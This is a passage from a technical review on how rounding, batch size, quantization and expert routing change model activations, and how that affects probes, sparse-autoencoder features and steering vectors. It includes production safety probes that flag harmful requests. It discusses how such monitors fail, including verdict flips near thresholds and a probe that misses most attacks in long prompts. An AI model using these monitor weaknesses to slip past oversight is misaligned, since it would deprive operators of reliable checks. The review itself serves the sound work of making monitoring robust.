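For monitors that rely on nearest neighbours, Khatri compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours between runs, dividing the number common to both runs by the number that appeared in either. Replacing one of the ten gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. In bf16, the overlap at the prompt was about 0.95, as it would be if about a quarter of the examples had one neighbour replaced and the rest had none.

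By token 20, the overlap had fallen to about 0.45. An example can lose neighbours even when its own text stays the same, because the neighbours' text may have changed. A monitor that compares new activations with a fixed stored collection would avoid that part of the problem. Khatri didn't build such a monitor, so its flip rate is unknown. If it took a majority vote among ten neighbours, replacing one could change the result only when the vote was close.

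The top-ranked item in a long list can be much less stable. To identify model families by their outputs, Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, gave models thousands of inputs, each made of one token repeated twice, and recorded the top-scoring next token. Switching from fp32 to bf16 changed 2% of these readings on one model and 80% on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Larger Pythia models were more stable, but size alone doesn't explain the differences, since a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters changed on only about 4% of inputs. Regrouping the inputs into different batches changed 163 of 3,683 readings in bf16 and none of 18,254 in fp32.

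These readings are token choices rather than activations, and after such an unnatural input, no token may be clearly the most likely. But interpretability researchers also use readouts that select the highest-scoring item from a long list, such as the top token in the logit lens, and near-ties could make those unstable too.

Vera Zúñiga found that excluding inputs whose top two tokens have similar scores can remove real differences between models along with rounding differences. Without this exclusion, two Pythia models that differed only in whether their developers had removed duplicate training documents gave different results on 36% of inputs, and the same weights in two number formats gave different results on 29%. With it, the rates fell to 0.19% and 0.17%. Results were then stable across number formats, but the difference between the two models was almost the same size as the difference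 between formats.

### Probes in production

Published accounts of production probes focus on problems other than rounding. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but reports no comparison of number formats or batch sizes between training and serving. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained and tested the probes on activations saved to disk, so the error rates wouldn't reveal a mismatch with the live server.

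The failures they did find were far larger than the effects of rounding in Khatri's tests. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens and was trained only on shorter prompts missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A developer with limited time has good reason to work on failures like this before rounding.

Khatri trained each probe only once, so couldn't measure how much retraining alone would change the results. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each probe design on public datasets, using different random starting points. The best copy's AUROC was on average 1.1 percentage points above the median copy's, compared with the 0.05-point difference caused by a change of configuration in Khatri's tests. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks differ and the best of 100 is an extreme case, but it suggests that retraining a probe can change its results more than rounding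 does.

The Gemini probes score only the user's input, as did the probes that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Khatri's prompt results apply most directly to these probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system whose probe scores the answer while the model is writing it, so rounding differences can change the text it scores. During training, this probe averages its scores over a window of neighbouring tokens so that one unusually high score doesn't trigger an alarm. Averaging at serving time would also reduce rounding noise (to a quarter with 16 tokens, if the tokens' errors were independent), but it can't compensate for a different answer.

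Anthropic's complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. At Khatri's prompt flip rate of 0.076%, 760 verdicts per million would change, which is more than the number of exchanges flagged. That rate almost certainly doesn't apply to this traffic, because nearly all of it should be far from such a strict threshold. An operator would learn more by processing the same traffic twice and counting how many of the exchanges flagged the first time are flagged again.

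Two-stage systems reduce the effect of borderline flips. In one of the Gemini designs, the probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8% of requests to a language model. If rounding moves a score into or out of the range that the probe passes on, a different classifier decides, and the verdict changes only if the two classifiers disagree. The language model's verdict may also vary, even though it always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines got 80 different answers to one prompt from a server that chose tokens this way, whereas Kramár and colleagues treat the model's answers as free of random variation.

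### Re-encoding the generated text

One of the remedies Khatri recommends is re-encoding, in which the operator probes the finished answer in a second pass under a fixed configuration. The probe's result then depends only on the text, and anyone with the same weights and setup can check it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rerunning its code on a fixed setup (one GPU, one 8-bit model and a fixed random seed) reproduces every number except the judge scores.

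fp32 is a good choice for the second pass if the operator can afford it. On an A100 GPU, at least 99.9% of Llama's and Qwen's fp32 prompt activations were bit-identical across batch sizes. Gemma's, on a different GPU, varied by about half a millionth of their length.

Re-encoding makes the probe's verdict on a given text repeatable, but if a server generates two different answers to the same prompt, the verdicts on them may still disagree. It therefore addresses the flip rate of about 0.15% for matching text but not the 12.9% rate for diverged text. Two researchers who work from the same saved answer already avoid most of the flips, and using a fixed configuration removes the few that remain. If each has to generate the answer independently, they need batch-invariant decoding.

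The saved answer should include the token IDs, because tokenizing the text again may produce different tokens. The operator also has to save everything the model read before the answer, including any system prompt, because small changes to the input can matter. During the work for *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), corrupted line endings changed a result, and the code now checks that prompts are identical byte for byte before scoring them.

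The main drawback of a second pass is that it usually doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, as Qin and colleagues' comparison of prefill with decode suggests. This matters to an investigator examining a borderline alarm. If the original run included steering, the second pass must apply the same steering at the same tokens, or it will show how the unmodified model processes the text instead of how the steered model generated it.

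Re-encoding every answer also adds another pass through the model, which uses up much of the computation a probe saves. That pass can process all the tokens in parallel, so it takes less GPU time than generating the answer, but it can't begin until the text exists. A monitor that has to stop a harmful answer midway would need to re-encode it piece by piece or act on the original activations. An operator could instead let the live probe make the immediate decision and re-encode only the answers it flags or scores close to the threshold.

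## Whether findings carry over to quantized models

Quantizing a model's weights can change its activations much more than changing the batch size, which moved bf16 activations by about 1% of their length in Khatri's tests. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) quantized two models with about 2 billion parameters and found that activations averaged over a text moved by 7–11% in a 4-bit format and 2–3% in an 8-bit format. A probe, SAE feature or steering vector from the original model may therefore fit the quantized model's activations less well, and running the server in a deterministic mode will not fix this.

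### What a server may quantize

An operator can quantize the weights, the activations, the KV cache, or any combination of these. Quantizing only the weights saves memory. Eight billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits each, but about 4 GB at 4 bits. The GPU converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers just before multiplying, so the activations keep their usual format even though their values change. Quantizing the activations too lets the GPU multiply in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but rounds each activation vector before multiplying it by a weight matrix. Quantizing the KV cache rounds the stored keys and values, so attention to earlier tokens introduces errors into a token's activations even if the weights aren't quantized.

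The formats differ in how they space the available values. INT8 spaces them evenly, as the integers from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale. FP8 values are closer together near zero because the format is floating-point. In its most common variant, neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.125 apart, sixteen times as far as in bf16. Four-bit formats have only 16 values, which NF4 spaces unevenly to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually have.

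The simplest way to quantize weights is to round each one to the nearest available value. With b bits, the largest available integer is q = 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, and for one row of a weight matrix

s = (largest absolute weight in the row) / q

quantized weight = s × round(weight / s)

Take a row with the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. At 4 bits, q is 7, so the scale s is 0.1.

| Weight | Weight / s | Rounded | Quantized weight | Error |
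|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

For the input (2, 1, 1, 3), the original row gives 1.31 and the quantized row gives 1.20. At 8 bits the result would be 1.306.

A single large weight makes rounding coarser for the whole row. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three weights would all become zero. To limit this damage, many methods use a separate scale for each small group of weights. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original on sample text, and AWQ uses activation statistics to find the weights that most need protection.

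Unlike batch noise, this error is the same every time the same input is run, so averaging repeated runs won't remove it. Adding a constant won't correct it either, because the error changes with the input. For (1, 1, 1, 1) it is −0.03 instead of −0.11.

### How many SAE features survive

For the main comparison of SAE features before and after rounding, Duan used Gemma-2-2B and a published SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the original model's residual stream at layer 12. Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights with the formula above, using one scale per output of each matrix, and ran both versions on the same 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

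Duan counted a feature as active if it was above zero on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, which left 7,144 features. Duan classified a feature as surviving if its values in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9, damaged if the correlation was below 0.5, and degraded if it was in between.

Suppose quantization adds noise that is unrelated to the feature's value. The correlation is then

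c = 1 / √(1 + (noise / signal)²)

where both quantities are standard deviations across tokens. It falls to 0.9 when the noise is about half as large as the feature's own variation. A degraded feature may thus still carry a good deal of information.

| Weights | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Damaged | Perplexity | Pythia-70M: survived | Damaged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% |
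| INT7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% |
| INT6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% |
| INT5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% |
| INT4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% |

Each bit removed roughly doubled the average weight error, from 1.2% at 8 bits to 21% at 4 bits. The features degraded gradually. At INT6, almost half of Gemma's features had fallen below 0.9, but none below 0.5. The survival rate also depends on the threshold. For Pythia at INT6, it would be 80% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95.

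Duan's main evidence that perplexity can miss feature damage is that Gemma's perplexity improved at INT7, and this improvement also appeared on five random samples of the text. But unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 458 when Duan fed it separate blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 when a sliding window gave it more context. Even 46 is surprisingly high for this model on encyclopedia articles. One possible cause is that the special token that normally opens a text was missing, since Gemma models predict poorly without it. If the model was not working normally, the 6% improvement after rounding may be weak evidence about normal use. On Pythia, perplexity rose at every step, so it did reflect some of the damage.

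The INT4 figures need the most caution because the 12.4% survival rate comes from a cruder 4-bit model than most servers run. That model used one scale per output, and its perplexity rose by 46%, which few operators would accept in deployment. GPTQ, AWQ or smaller weight groups should do better.

Depth also matters. When Duan repeated the Pythia test two layers earlier, 99.95% of features survived INT6, compared with 62.4% in the main test. The two tests used different SAEs, so error that builds up with depth may not be the only reason for the gap. Duan tested Gemma at only one layer, so it is unclear how its other layers would fare.

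### Which features are fragile

A feature's highest value anywhere in the text was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma, 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived INT6, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks. For Pythia, the rates were 13% and 96%.

Duan also used four statistics from the original model to predict which features would survive quantization: how often each feature was active, its mean value, its peak, and the ratio of peak to mean. On features it hadn't seen, the predictor ranked a surviving Gemma feature above a non-surviving one 97% of the time. Frequently active features failed more often than rare, specialized ones. A researcher could use such a predictor to choose robust features before getting access to the quantized server, though its cut-offs would need recalibrating for another quantizer.

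Mostly the same features failed when Duan instead pruned the weights, setting the smallest 16–18% to zero. On Gemma, the two sets of failed features overlapped by 0.79 (the number that failed under both methods, divided by the number that failed under at least one). Two unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.37. Weak features therefore seem vulnerable to changes to the weights in general, not just to rounding.

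In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on the original models reconstructed the pruned models' activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the pruned models. This is compatible with Duan's results, because an SAE can reconstruct a compressed model's activations accurately even if many features respond to somewhat different tokens. If the same holds for quantization, which Gupte and colleagues did not test, a researcher could keep using the original SAE on a quantized model but would have to recheck what individual features mean.

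Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached a milder conclusion by counting individual MLP neurons in six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of dead neurons, which stay near zero on every input, barely changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. But the count could stay stable even if different neurons were dead, just as a probe's accuracy could stay stable while its individual predictions changed.

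Counts of the neurons that contributed most to the model's answers were less stable. In Mistral-7B's first layer, the count fell from 513 to 444 at 8 bits and 142 at 4 bits. In Qwen-7B's first layer, it fell from 816 to 439 at 8 bits but only to 700 at 4 bits. Rounding error is larger at 4 bits, so its size can't explain why Qwen's count fell further at 8 bits. The count may be sensitive to any small disturbance. Singh and Sajjad saw no drastic change overall, but some accuracy losses were large, such as the 17 percentage points that the 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost on film-review sentiment.

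### Steering vectors and maps

Steering has carried over better to quantized models. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in fp16, INT8 and NF4. They used the same examples to compute a separate steering vector for each version of a model, subtracting the average activation on one set (such as negative sentences) from the average on a contrasting set (such as positive sentences). Cosine similarity with the fp16 vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4.

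Cosine similarity makes such changes look small. The distance between two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c is √(2 − 2c) times their length, so a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a relative distance of 14%, and 0.945 to 33%. By this measure, NF4 changed the steering vectors far more than changing the batch size affected the activations in Khatri's tests.

The steering vectors still worked in the quantized models. For sentiment, Bhandari and Wade steered each version to a comparable change in tone, then measured how far its score fell on the GSM8K mathematics questions. The score fell 1.0 percentage points less in INT8 than in fp16, with a 90% interval from 2.6 less to 0.7 more. That interval lies within the 3-point margin they had set in advance for equivalence. The NF4 interval, from 6.7 points less to 3.3 more, was too wide for a conclusion. Strong steering of reasoning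 length made the output collapse in all three formats, at broadly similar strengths.

Without any steering, Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy fell from 54.5% in fp16 to 36.5% in NF4, while the other three models lost between two and five points. Yet NF4 changed Llama-3.1-8B's steering vectors the most, and that model's accuracy fell by only two points. Four models provide only weak evidence, but the results support Duan's warning that a benchmark score is a poor guide to what has changed inside a model.

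A researcher who brings a published vector to a quantized server applies an fp16 vector to a quantized model. Bhandari and Wade did not test this, but Makarov did, on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. Makarov tried to make the models' text less toxic, using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments to find the steering directions. The simplest method added the difference between the average activations of the two sets to every token. A more elaborate method, the selective map, sorted the activations into clusters and pushed each token mainly in the direction belonging to its nearest clusters.

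On the NF4 models, Makarov compared maps fitted at full precision with maps refitted on the quantized model's own activations. For both methods, the difference in toxicity was never statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The 95% intervals are consistent with at most a modest increase in toxicity from reusing the full-precision maps, equal to 14% of the toxicity that remained under the single vector. At the highest strength, the selective map removed 88–92% of the toxicity of the unsteered quantized models, with or without refitting.

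NF4 quantization alone raised the toxicity of unsteered Granite by 12%. A researcher who compared a steered NF4 model with an unsteered fp16 one would therefore misjudge the effect of steering, so the baseline has to be the unsteered NF4 model.

Both studies used the bitsandbytes quantization library but describe its INT8 method differently. Bhandari and Wade treat it as weight-only, while Makarov reports that it also does most of the multiplication in 8 bits. If Makarov's description applies to both studies, their INT8 results include some activation rounding. Neither study tested FP8 or a quantized KV cache.

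### Does averaging protect steering vectors?

Averaging may explain why these findings differ from Duan's. A feature's value at one token includes all of that token's error, but a steering vector is an average over many examples, which should remove most of the error. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so averaging over 2,000 texts would reduce them about 45-fold.

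But weight errors are not independent from one example to the next. Consider a single weight matrix W with a fixed error E, and let a and b be the average inputs for the two sets of examples. The difference between the average outputs is

(W + E)a − (W + E)b = W(a − b) + E(a − b)

The error common to both sets cancels, but E(a − b) remains however many examples the researcher adds. Makarov's measurements fit this account. NF4 moved the difference of averages by 11–13% of its length, slightly more than the 7–11% for the activations of individual texts. This account can't be the whole explanation, because later layers apply nonlinear functions that make some of the error vary irregularly between examples, and averaging reduces that part.

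Signal strength probably matters more. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. Suppose an activation has length 100 and quantization moves it by 10 in a random direction. The error along any one feature's direction is typically 10/√2304, or about 0.2. If a feature varies by 5 from token to token, its values before and after quantization would have a correlation above 0.99, but if it varies by only 0.3, the correlation would be about 0.83. This is consistent with Duan's results, in which peak values were important. Researchers build steering vectors from examples that differ strongly in the property being steered, then add them to the residual stream at high strength, so an error of about 10% in the direction does little harm.

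Makarov's selective map is further evidence that more than averages survive quantization. It chooses a direction for each token from that token's own activation, and it still worked under NF4 quantization. This evidence is indirect, because toxicity averaged over 3,000 prompts doesn't show whether each token got the same shift as it did before quantization. A proper test would measure feature correlations and steering vectors on the same quantized copy of Gemma-2-2B. Duan and Makarov both used that model at about the same depth, but with different quantizers.

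### When quantization breaks the computation

With few enough bits, whether findings transfer becomes moot because the model no longer does the same computation. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, using factual prompts such as "The capital of France is", mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPTQ with one scale per 128 weights, which is closer to real deployments than Duan's rounding.

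Llama lost more accuracy at 4 bits than people usually expect from 4-bit models. Zhou's team tested the 4-bit version on 7,777 prompts that Llama completed correctly at full precision, and it got 2,116 (27%) wrong. For the other three models they tested, the share was about 12%. The right answer usually stayed among the top few candidates, though, and in predictions read from the middle layers it emerged at about the usual depth, but more weakly.

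To test whether the rest of the computation still worked, they patched the full-precision model's activation into the 4-bit model at one token and layer. Doing this in the early layers, at the last token of the subject ("France"), largely restored the correct prediction, so the later 4-bit layers could still use an accurate input. The 50 strongest directions of variation in the activations also changed little between the two models, with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for prompts that the 4-bit model got wrong. They call this failure mode signal degradation.

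At 2 bits, the similarity was close to zero, and inserting accurate activations at the subject didn't help. The team calls this computation collapse. Quantizing only the first two layers to 2 bits cut accuracy to 42% on prompts that both the full-precision and 4-bit models had answered correctly. Quantizing the first six cut it to 2.5%, even though all later layers ran at full precision.

Signal degradation was partly repairable. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits corrected 68% of the 4-bit model's mistakes, and amplifying the logits from its most confident layer as well raised this to 75%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the test set contained only prompts that the 4-bit model had failed. On some of those, the right and wrong answers presumably had nearly equal scores, so any other rounding of the weights might have fixed the mistake.

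Zhou and colleagues stress that the two failure modes are not tied to particular bit widths. Duan's simple INT4 rounding damaged more than half of Gemma's features, whereas GPTQ at 4 bits left Llama's main directions largely intact. Judging whether a finding is likely to carry over therefore requires knowing the quantization method and weight group size as well as the bit width. A finding about a single fact or feature has to be checked directly, even in a good 4-bit model.

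### Moving a probe to a quantized server

None of these studies trained a probe on a full-precision model and then applied it to a quantized one, but an estimate is possible. In Khatri's tests, batch noise of about 1% flipped 0.14% of verdicts on prompts, and the number of flips grew in proportion to the noise, so an error ten times as large would flip about 1.4%. The estimate is rough because it combines different models and assumes that quantization error is no more aligned with the probe than batch noise is.

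Unlike batch noise, a fixed error can also shift most scores in the same direction. Suppose a monitor's scores on harmless text follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its alarm threshold is set 3 above the mean. It flags 0.13% of harmless texts. If quantization raises every score by 0.3, it flags 0.35%, although the ranking of the texts hasn't changed. The operator can correct this by running harmless text through the quantized server and resetting the threshold, without retraining the probe. If the ranking has changed too, the probe needs retraining on activations from that server.

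### Models released in low precision

Some models have no publicly available higher-precision version. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in FP8 and published FP8 weights in December 2024. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 32 weights shares a scale. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with most of its weights as 4-bit integers.

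The developer may still have a higher-precision copy of the weights, since developers usually keep one during training because a single update is often too small to change a rounded weight. In quantization-aware training, which Moonshot used, the developer rounds the weights during training, and the optimizer adjusts the higher-precision copy so that the rounded model performs well. Because users only talk to the rounded model, the higher-precision copy isn't necessarily a truer version of it.

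The natural reference is therefore the released weights, expanded to a wider format and run in research software. For MXFP4 this expansion is normally exact, because the scales are powers of two. A stored value of 1.5 with a scale of 0.25 becomes 0.375, which bf16 can represent exactly. The expanded file is nearly four times as large but contains no new information, so bf16 weights found online aren't necessarily a higher-precision original. DeepSeek-V3's FP8 weights have scales that needn't be powers of two, so converting the weights to bf16 can round them a second time. Expanding them to fp32 instead makes that extra error negligible.

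With this reference, the served run and the reference run start from the same weights, but their arithmetic can differ. One engine may expand 4-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying, while another also rounds the activations to 8 bits. A provider may also quantize the released weights further, for example by serving an FP8 model at 4 bits. The released model then takes the place of the full-precision original in Duan's test. All three examples are mixture-of-experts models, so their routing can differ too.

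## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a layer's single MLP block with a set of small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Each of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts and uses eight per token, so the model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token.

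### How a small difference becomes a jump

The router is usually a single matrix. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the standard form. For a token whose vector x enters the block,

s = Wx + b

S = the k experts with the highest scores in s

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), for i in S and summing over j in S

output = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summing over i in S

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its gate weight. The model adds the result to the residual stream. Designs vary slightly. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for instance, the gate weights of the chosen experts don't sum to one, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that process every token.

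While the chosen set S stays the same, the output changes smoothly with x. Suppose, though, that experts a and b rank k-th and (k+1)-th with nearly equal scores, and rounding swaps them. Expert b then enters with almost the same gate weight g that a had, and the output changes by

g × (E_b(x) − E_a(x)).

This expression doesn't depend on the size of the rounding error. More precise arithmetic makes swaps rarer, but each swap is as large as before. The gate weight limits the effect of a swap, because the expert that drops out is the lowest-ranked of those chosen. If the eighth expert scores 1 below seven equal ones, its gate weight is 1/(7e + 1), or about 5%.

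Near-ties between router scores are common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores in OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, depending on the model and text, and 62–79% of gaps were below 0.1.

If a router computes its scores in bf16, a gap of 0.047 between two experts can disappear. Felicio doesn't report how large the scores are, but if they lie between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0625 apart. Scores of 10.020 for expert 90 and 9.973 for expert 12 would then both round to 10, and a kernel that breaks ties by taking the lower-numbered expert would pick expert 12. If expert 90's score came out as 10.032 in another batch, it would round to 10.0625, and the kernel would pick expert 90. A shift of 0.012 would have changed the expert,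 although the gap was four times as large. About a quarter of pairs with this gap would round to the same value. Computing the scores in fp32 would prevent such ties, but not the swaps caused by rounding differences already present in x.

*MoE Pretraining* (2026) supports this account of where swaps occur. It compares training runs that start out differing only in rounding or in how the work is divided among processors. Early in training, the routing decisions that changed had a median gap 380 to 700 times smaller than that of the decisions that didn't.

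Rare swaps add up over depth. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of choosing different experts, the share of tokens with at least one change over 48 layers would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%.

A swap in one layer changes the input to every later router, so the layers aren't independent. Attention also passes the change on to later tokens through the keys and values.

### How often two engines choose different experts

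The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, which uses separate programs for inference and training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the experts selected in two such programs. Qwen3-30B-A3B first answered 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, and the same text was then run through Megatron, a training program. This is much like comparing a served run with a reference run, since the weights and text were the same.

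About 10% of routing decisions differed, counting one decision per token per layer. The average token went to different experts in about six layers, and 94% of tokens did so in at least one. If changes were independent at 10% per layer, more than 99% of tokens would have at least one change, so the changes seem to cluster somewhat on particular tokens.

Ma's team also measured how far apart the two programs' next-token probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. To find out how much of the difference came from routing, they recorded the experts that SGLang chose and made Megatron use them. They call this rollout routing replay. If S_served is the recorded set and s the second program's own scores, the gate weights become

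gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), for i in S_served and summing over j in S_served.

Replay fixes which experts run, but the second program still computes their weights and outputs. Replay halved the KL divergence between the programs to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value. Tokens whose probability differed between the programs by more than a factor of two became about a tenth as common. The comparison with the dense model is only rough because the two models differ in size as well as design, but the halving was measured on the same MoE model with and without replay.

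Later systems have adopted the method. *Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning engine, reports that replay reduced the log-probability mismatch between SGLang and Megatron by about 38% on the same model. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay of vLLM's routing choices the most important MoE-specific change for stable training.

These figures reflect every difference between two programs, including their kernels and how they divide the work, so they don't show how often server load alone changes a route. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the batch and counted distinct answers. Qwen3-8B gave one answer, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two each, and the MoE model gpt-oss-20b gave three or four. But the models also differed in size, prompt and software, and the experiments didn't record expert choices, so the extra answers may come from routing or from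 ordinary near-ties between tokens.

### How much a changed route matters

Felicio tested this with quantized models, leaving the routers in bf16. Felicio ran each quantized model and the original on the same fixed text and counted how often their top-scoring next tokens differed. At 4 bits, the set of selected experts changed in 40–57% of all combinations of layer and token position. Felicio then repeated each run using the original model's scores in every router, which fixed both the experts and their gate weights. The top-token changes that disappeared must have come from routing, and they made up 7–15% of the total at 4 bits and 48–66% at 8 bits.

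A rough calculation suggests why routing accounts for a larger share of changes when there is less error. With simple rounding, the error and its direct effect on the logits are about 18 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4 bits. Swaps also become about 18 times rarer, but each is as large as before. If a token undergoes many swaps that push the logits in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, so it shrinks only about fourfold. If routing accounts for 11% of changes at 4 bits, changes are proportional to the total disturbance, and the two effects combine like independent errors, then routing would account for about 58% at 8 bits, which is within the measured range. The close match is probably partly luck, since the number of swaps can't stay proportional to the error once half of all sets have changed. Felicio adds that exact ties in the bf16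 scores may inflate the 8-bit figure.

The replay results suggest that routing accounts for a smaller share of the differences when two engines run identical weights and differ only in rounding. Felicio found that the frequency of top-token changes grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the divergence, as Ma's team did, would remove only about 30% of those changes. That experiment let the gate weights vary and used different text, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

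In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much less harm from changed routes. They quantized three models and counted how many of each token's chosen experts changed in an average layer.

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Changed at 8 bits | Changed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
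| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

In OLMoE, nearly all the changes were between the eighth and ninth ranks. Sakthivel's team ran the full-precision OLMoE with the experts that its 4-bit version had chosen. This raised the model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.0023. Full 4-bit quantization raised it by 0.087, so the changed routes accounted for only 2.7% of the increase. As a control, the team replayed the full-precision model's own routes and got exactly the original loss. They conclude that experts near the cutoff can largely substitute for one another. Keeping the routers at 16 bits made the 4-bit model slightly worse, although fewer experts changed.

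The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Some swaps lower the loss and others raise it, so their effects partly cancel in the average. Felicio counted every changed top token, whether the new one was better or worse. Similarly, Khatri found that a probe's accuracy can stay level while many of its classifications flip. For a researcher who needs to reproduce an activation, even a swap that improves the prediction is a discrepancy.

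The average also hides differences between tokens. Yoon's team sampled 32 alternative sets of eight experts for each token at Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer, using correct solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped tokens by the average probability that the alternative sets gave to the actual next token. For the 79% of tokens where this average was above 90%, the best set raised the probability by only 0.2 percentage points over the router's choice. For the 7% where it was at most 50%, the best set raised the probability from 40% to 61%. A single swap near the cutoff should usually matter less, because these sets could differ from the router's choice in several experts and the comparison takes the best of 33. But the result suggests that routing noise matters most where the model's prediction is uncertain, which is also where rounding most easily changes the next token.

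An expert swap can leave the first few generated tokens unchanged. In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) traced an example in DeepSeek-V4-Flash after changing only the rounding and order of addition used to combine the experts' outputs. For the prompt "why the sheep", this slightly changed one layer's output, and the next layer's router replaced one of its six experts. The first four generated tokens stayed the same, but the fifth changed from "fold" to "pen".

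In another of Zhu's runs, two versions chose the same next token but had different stored attention states. When Zhu added the difference to the unmodified run's state, that run reproduced the other version's later activations, routes and text exactly. So two served runs whose text matches so far can have different activations and later diverge. Adding the experts' 16-bit outputs in fp32 kept every route and token the same in Zhu's tests, while rounding to bf16 after each addition changed the routes in all 192 test conditions. Zhu chose these disturbances deliberately and doesn't claim to measure how often they happen on a real server.

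### When other requests fill an expert

Some MoE designs let one user's request affect another's even in exact arithmetic. They limit how many tokens an expert may process at once, so that a popular expert doesn't delay the whole batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines the limit as

C = γ × (average number of tokens per expert)

where the operator chooses the capacity factor γ. In a batch of 512 tokens, with eight of 128 experts per token, each expert receives 32 tokens on average. If γ is 1.5, the limit is 48. When 60 tokens choose the same expert, 12 of them have to do without it.

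Under one common rule, when more tokens are routed to an expert than it can take, the model drops the ones that come last. *OpenMoE* (2024) gives the example of an expert that handles newline characters. A text with many newlines soon fills it, and the model drops later tokens routed to it. If the limit covers the whole batch, those newlines can come from another user's request. A dropped token's residual stream doesn't receive that expert's contribution, and if all the token's experts are full, it receives nothing from the layer's routed experts.

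In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens it will process. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) notes that inputs in a batch can then affect one another's computation, because they compete for a fixed number of places. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) avoids this by comparing each token's score with a fixed threshold, so routing at inference doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

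Batch-invariant kernels can't correct these effects, because the other requests change which operations the model performs on a token, not just how it rounds the results. A researcher would see activations that usually repeat exactly but occasionally jump when the server is busy.

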